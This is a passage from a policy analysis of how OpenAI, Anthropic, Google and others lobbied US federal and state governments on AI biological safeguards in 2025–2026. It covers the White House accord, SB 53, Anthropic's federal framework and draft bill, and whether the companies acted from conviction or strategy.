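On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Panjabi's objection that the accord lets companies define their own safeguards applies to biology, because an auditor could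 confirm that Anthropic runs the filter it describes without checking whether the filter misses too much.

Still, in the accord the companies made a public promise to the president, and breaking it could embarrass them. A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The only new federal requirement on biological risk in the following weeks was the November policy on synthetic DNA, which does not cover AI developers.

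### How federal pressure changes the evidence

The table sets Anthropic's decisions on biology beside the main federal steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause but keeps its biological and chemical safeguards | Catastrophic risk in general |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order on early access to models | Cyber |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with almost all biology questions rerouted | Biology, chemistry and cyber |
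| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Cyber |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology filter and keeps the block on dual-use research | Biology |
| September 1 | Anthropic reports the first participants in an access program developed with the government | Biology |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Advanced AI in general |

The February decision and the design of the June filter are the most useful evidence of motive. Anthropic must have planned the filter before June 9. It may have known that an order was coming, but the drafts of that order concerned hacking, and no federal official had publicly asked for a filter that blocked students' questions about cells. The breadth of the block at launch therefore fits conviction better than a wish to please Washington, although it also let Anthropic start selling the model sooner.

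The decisions of August and September are harder to interpret. In the earlier illustrative calculation, keeping an unpopular safeguard raised the probability of conviction from 50 to 86 percent, because a strategic company with no regulator watching had only a 10 percent chance of keeping it. After the directive, a strategic company had good reason to avoid another safeguard failure. If its chance of keeping the safeguard rose to 50 percent, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2, and keeping the safeguard would raise the probability of conviction only to about 55 percent.

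The true figure for biology is probably somewhere between these two, because the pressure was mainly about cyber. That summer, Anthropic made its cyber filter stricter after the government intervened, then relaxed its biology filter for everyday questions five or six weeks later. If Anthropic had been keeping the biology filter only for fear of the Commerce Department, it would have had some reason to wait longer before relaxing it. But Anthropic was developing its access program for biologists with the government, so officials may have known about the change and had no objection.

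From mid-2026, a company's keeping its biological safeguards is no longer evidence of how it behaves without federal involvement. That inference was reasonable for about sixteen months, from the revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 to the early summer of 2026, though even then CAISI was testing models for biological risk and European and state rules were coming.

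## What the companies asked governments for

The most direct evidence for the strategy explanation is what the companies have asked governments for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sent the White House a list of requests in March 2025, shortly before they tightened their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked for quite different things.

### The March 2025 submissions

The White House had invited comments on its coming AI Action Plan, and Anthropic responded on March 6, eleven weeks before it activated ASL-3. Anthropic (2025) urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and to develop national security tests for powerful foreign and domestic models with help from the intelligence agencies. It warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It added that R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,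 had answered most questions about making such weapons, even openly malicious ones.

Anthropic thought the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. But it wanted the government to first build the capacity to gather that evidence, so the proposal would not have bound anyone soon.

OpenAI's proposals followed a week later, signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) offered a partnership on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies would share what they knew about their models. In return, the government would give them classified intelligence on CBRN and cyber threats, an easier route to federal contracts and protection from liability. This would exempt them from state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had already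 vetoed. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and acknowledged that only Congress could override state law. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) summarized the offer as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models. Two years earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models.

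Google wrote on the same day as OpenAI and also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It still wanted the government to be able to evaluate models for CBRN risks, an area where the government has expertise that companies lack.

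| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN testing | Federal tests, mandatory if the evidence justifies it | Voluntary, with classified intelligence for the companies | Voluntary tests led by the Commerce Department |
| State laws | No request for relief among its security proposals | Exemption for companies that take part | Federal override for frontier models |
| Liability | No request for protection among its security proposals | Protection for companies that take part | Developers not responsible for misuse by users |

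All three companies wanted federal experts to work on biological risk, and the Action Plan gave them that through CAISI. They disagreed about what duties developers should have to others. If someone made a pathogen with Gemini's help, Google's principle would shield Google from liability even if it had been careless with its filter. That would remove much of the pressure negligence law puts on companies to maintain good filters, including the safeguards Google was about to strengthen.

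Google also proposed that each developer's home government test its models and that other countries accept the results. This could have made CAISI the only government tester of American companies' models. But Britain's institute found the universal attacks that OpenAI later described in its system card for ChatGPT agent.

Anthropic was pleased with most of the finished Action Plan. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the recommendations reflect the company's own submission, but Anthropic still wanted transparency standards for AI developers and strict controls on chip exports.

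### The moratorium and SB 53

In June 2025, as the Senate considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed it in The New York Times. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports his argument that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor national policy. He proposed a federal law requiring developers of powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce national security risks. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, but that companies might have less reason to remain transparent as their models became more powerful.

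Amodei accepted that a national standard could later override state disclosure rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill's decade-long state regulatory freeze*. The moratorium would have overridden those rules without putting a federal rule in their place. Congress does not typically do this, according to a review of past cases by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

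In August 2025, OpenAI's Lehane asked California Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The Code demands more than SB 53 does, but a CAISI agreement is voluntary and requires only what the company has agreed to. The proposal would therefore have let a developer satisfy California's requirements with an agreement it could end. OpenAI already had both arrangements, so the proposal would have spared it a third set of duties. Californians would also have lost some public information, because the Code's reports are confidential.

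SB 53 as signed recognizes equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, weeks before Newsom signed it. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes the company as saying that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic already published most of what the bill required, so complying would take little extra work. The endorsement hurt the company more politically, because the White House wanted fewer state laws, and Sacks publicly attacked the company in October.

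### Money in elections

The disagreement over state laws then moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta financed its own committees for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

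Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's policy. Anthropic gave as a company to the side that had less money and opposed the administration's position. Either motive could explain that choice, because Anthropic helped candidates who favor laws it was already prepared to follow.

### From voluntary partnership to national rules

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI no longer insisted that everything be voluntary. In a blueprint that year, it proposed evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, a stronger CAISI, and a government resilience plan that included biodefense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, warns that OpenAI listed obligations as if they could all begin at once, although some depend on others that do not exist yet. Reuters reported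 on September 9 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, voluntary cooperation in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2026. Its biological safeguards became stricter throughout that period. If OpenAI had built them to win a particular kind of law, they should have changed when it began asking for another kind. Someone who thinks the safeguards were strategic could answer that visible safeguards help whatever a company asks for, because it can use them to show either that rules are workable or that they are unnecessary. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the strategic explanation nearly impossible to refute.

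Google also became more willing to accept federal oversight. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization" for the most advanced models, and no new regulatory regime for less capable AI where existing laws already apply.

Anthropic's proposals went furthest. In June 2026, it published a framework for a federal law covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, and certify each year that they had followed their own policy. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue.

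The framework is stricter than the state laws in some ways that matter for biological weapons. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 15 days even if nobody was hurt, whereas the three states require a report only after death or injury. The government would also get some power to block or deter a dangerous release. But Anthropic names only biological weapons, while the state laws name all four CBRN fields.

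Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and only on the subjects the federal law covers. It also said that following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that states should keep control of subjects such as child safety.

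### The draft bill of October 2026

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic's representatives had quietly shown members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the bill's conditions for stopping a model: there must be a foreseeable, imminent risk that it will cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

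Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

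The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and describe. The draft instead uses them to define when the government may stop a model. None of the three states has that power over a dangerous release, so in this respect Anthropic proposed a stronger law than the ones it would replace.

But the word "imminent" could make the power hard to use against biological risk. A model might make many slow weapons projects more likely to succeed without anyone being able to identify an attack about to happen. Anthropic's own policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model's danger is uncertain, which led the company to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4. Under its bill, the government would have to resolve that uncertainty before a model could be suspended, so a judge might well have refused to suspend Opus 4.

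Anthropic's spokesperson described the bill as representing the June proposals. The framework does include a court order requirement as one of several options, but it would let an agency seek remedies if a model posed a "significant" risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, or if the developer had skipped a required evaluation. If press accounts of the draft are complete, the bill sets a higher bar, allowing suspension only when the risk is imminent.

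The bill would also override some state rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* lists those on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the central duties in the state laws. Developers would instead have similar duties to the federal government, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower protections. If the federal duties covered only biological weapons, the override could end the states' disclosure rules on chemical weapons, depending on how Congress worded it.

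Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft would create a federal law, so it contradicts the June position only if that law is weaker than Anthropic had said it must be. It appears to be weaker on the power to suspend a model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive.

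Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require outside verifiers to have a license, while Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register.

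The original FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state obligations on AI developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that Congress will be much less likely to override state AI laws, though Trump can still veto whatever it passes.

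### Requests and pledges on biosecurity

In the open letter on DNA screening, rival AI companies asked for the same mandatory rule, which is rare. Alexandr Wang of Meta signed it along with his competitors, Hindustan Times reports. The rule would bind companies that make DNA, so it would cost AI developers almost nothing, and it might let them argue that stopping an attacker is the DNA makers' responsibility. Still, a supplier that refuses to ship a dangerous sequence protects people whichever AI model an attacker uses, including open-weight models with no safeguards, and anyone worried about engineered pathogens would want that.

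OpenAI and Anthropic also committed up to £200 million together to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which Britain set up in the autumn of 2026 with £100 million from the government. Google DeepMind agreed to work with the lab on research and to look into giving it trusted access to DeepMind's models. The lab is meant to speed up the search for medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

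If the companies pay the full amount, they will provide two-thirds of the money for a public laboratory that works on the dangers of their own products, which could become a problem if the lab has to criticize a sponsor. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on one developer, and a fund with two corporate sponsors and a government is a step in that direction. The pledges are better evidence of conviction than a public warning is, because they cost money and no law required them. But medical research is also a market for both companies, and they benefit from a friendly British government.

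### The charge of regulatory capture

Yann LeCun shares Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic uses warnings of catastrophe to get rules that help it. In November 2025 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that regulation would eliminate open models. Amodei had replied to the main charge in October. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and he pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller developers.

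The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. Suppose that complying with Anthropic's June framework costs $30 million a year regardless of a company's size. That would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $60 billion and 5 percent for one that earns $600 million. A developer that earns $400 million and spends little on research would pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest on companies just above the limit, and most start-ups are far below it.

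Amodei's reply is less convincing for larger competitors. xAI and Meta have published less about their safeguards than Anthropic has, so they would have to do more new work. LeCun's complaint also has some basis in the framework. The framework would let an agency act against a model that remains dangerous "even taking active safeguards into account", and an open-weight model has few safeguards that users cannot remove. A very capable open model could therefore fail where a closed model with the same abilities would pass. That may be the right result for public safety, but it would also help Anthropic, which sells closed models.

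The table applies three tests to the main requests. The entries are judgments about the likely effects, based on the published or reported terms.

| Request | Would it raise rivals' costs? | Would it bind the company itself? | Would it replace strict rules with milder ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025: voluntary access for state relief | No | Only as far as it chose | Yes |
| Google, March 2025: federal override, no liability for users' misuse | No | No | Yes |
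| Anthropic, March 2025: federal tests and tighter chip controls | Yes, mainly in China | Only if testing became mandatory | No |
| OpenAI, August 2025: European or federal arrangements count in California | No | Through commitments it had already made | Yes, if a company relied on the federal option |
| Anthropic, September 2025: support for SB 53 | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026: federal framework | Yes | Yes | No |
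| Anthropic, October 2026: draft bill | Yes | Yes, though suspension requires an imminent risk | Partly |
| Several companies, 2026: mandatory DNA screening | No | No | No |

In 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked for fewer binding rules, and none of their requests would have raised rivals' costs. Within five months, both had announced strict biological safeguards. Sacks's theory that companies warn of catastrophe to get regulation may describe Anthropic, but it can't explain why OpenAI and Google announced similar safeguards while seeking less regulation. A more plausible strategic motive for them is to persuade lawmakers that voluntary safeguards are enough.

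### Why lobbying reveals so little about motive

A company can support a law requiring safeguards out of sincere concern about misuse or because the law would help it against rivals. Suppose a strict biology filter costs a company 2 units of profit a year, and a company that filters alone loses another 3 to its rival. The company that filters loses 5 and its rival gains 3. If a law makes both filter, each loses 2, which leaves the first company 3 units better off than when it filtered alone and its rival 5 units worse off.

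A company that fears a pandemic will support a law requiring safeguards, and so will a company that cares only about profit, once it has built its own. The first wants its competitors to take precautions too, so that being careful no longer puts it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and mandatory testing is therefore weak evidence of whether it is motivated by safety or profit. Requests that would leave the company worse off, or would protect it without making anyone safer, are better evidence.

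Anthropic's June statement on liability is the clearest evidence that it acted from conviction. A company confident of meeting the federal rules would benefit greatly if compliance protected it from lawsuits, and OpenAI and Google had both asked for some protection. Anthropic opposed such protection for every developer, including itself. Its proposal on stolen weights also fits this motive fairly well, because it would require Anthropic to report an embarrassing failure that state law lets it keep private.

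The October draft contains the best evidence that Anthropic was acting strategically. Four months after a government directive had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, Anthropic proposed that only a judge could suspend a model. Requiring a court order is a reasonable protection against officials misusing that power, but Anthropic had a more recent reason than any other company to want it. The draft's override of state laws is harder to justify by safety alone. Anthropic could have made the federal rules a minimum and let states go further, as Trahan later proposed. A uniform rule saves a company work and prevents states from requiring stricter biological safeguards than Congress does.

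Strategy also better explains OpenAI's request to California, under which a voluntary agreement with CAISI would have been enough. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid duplicate paperwork without reducing protection, it could have asked California to accept only the European code.
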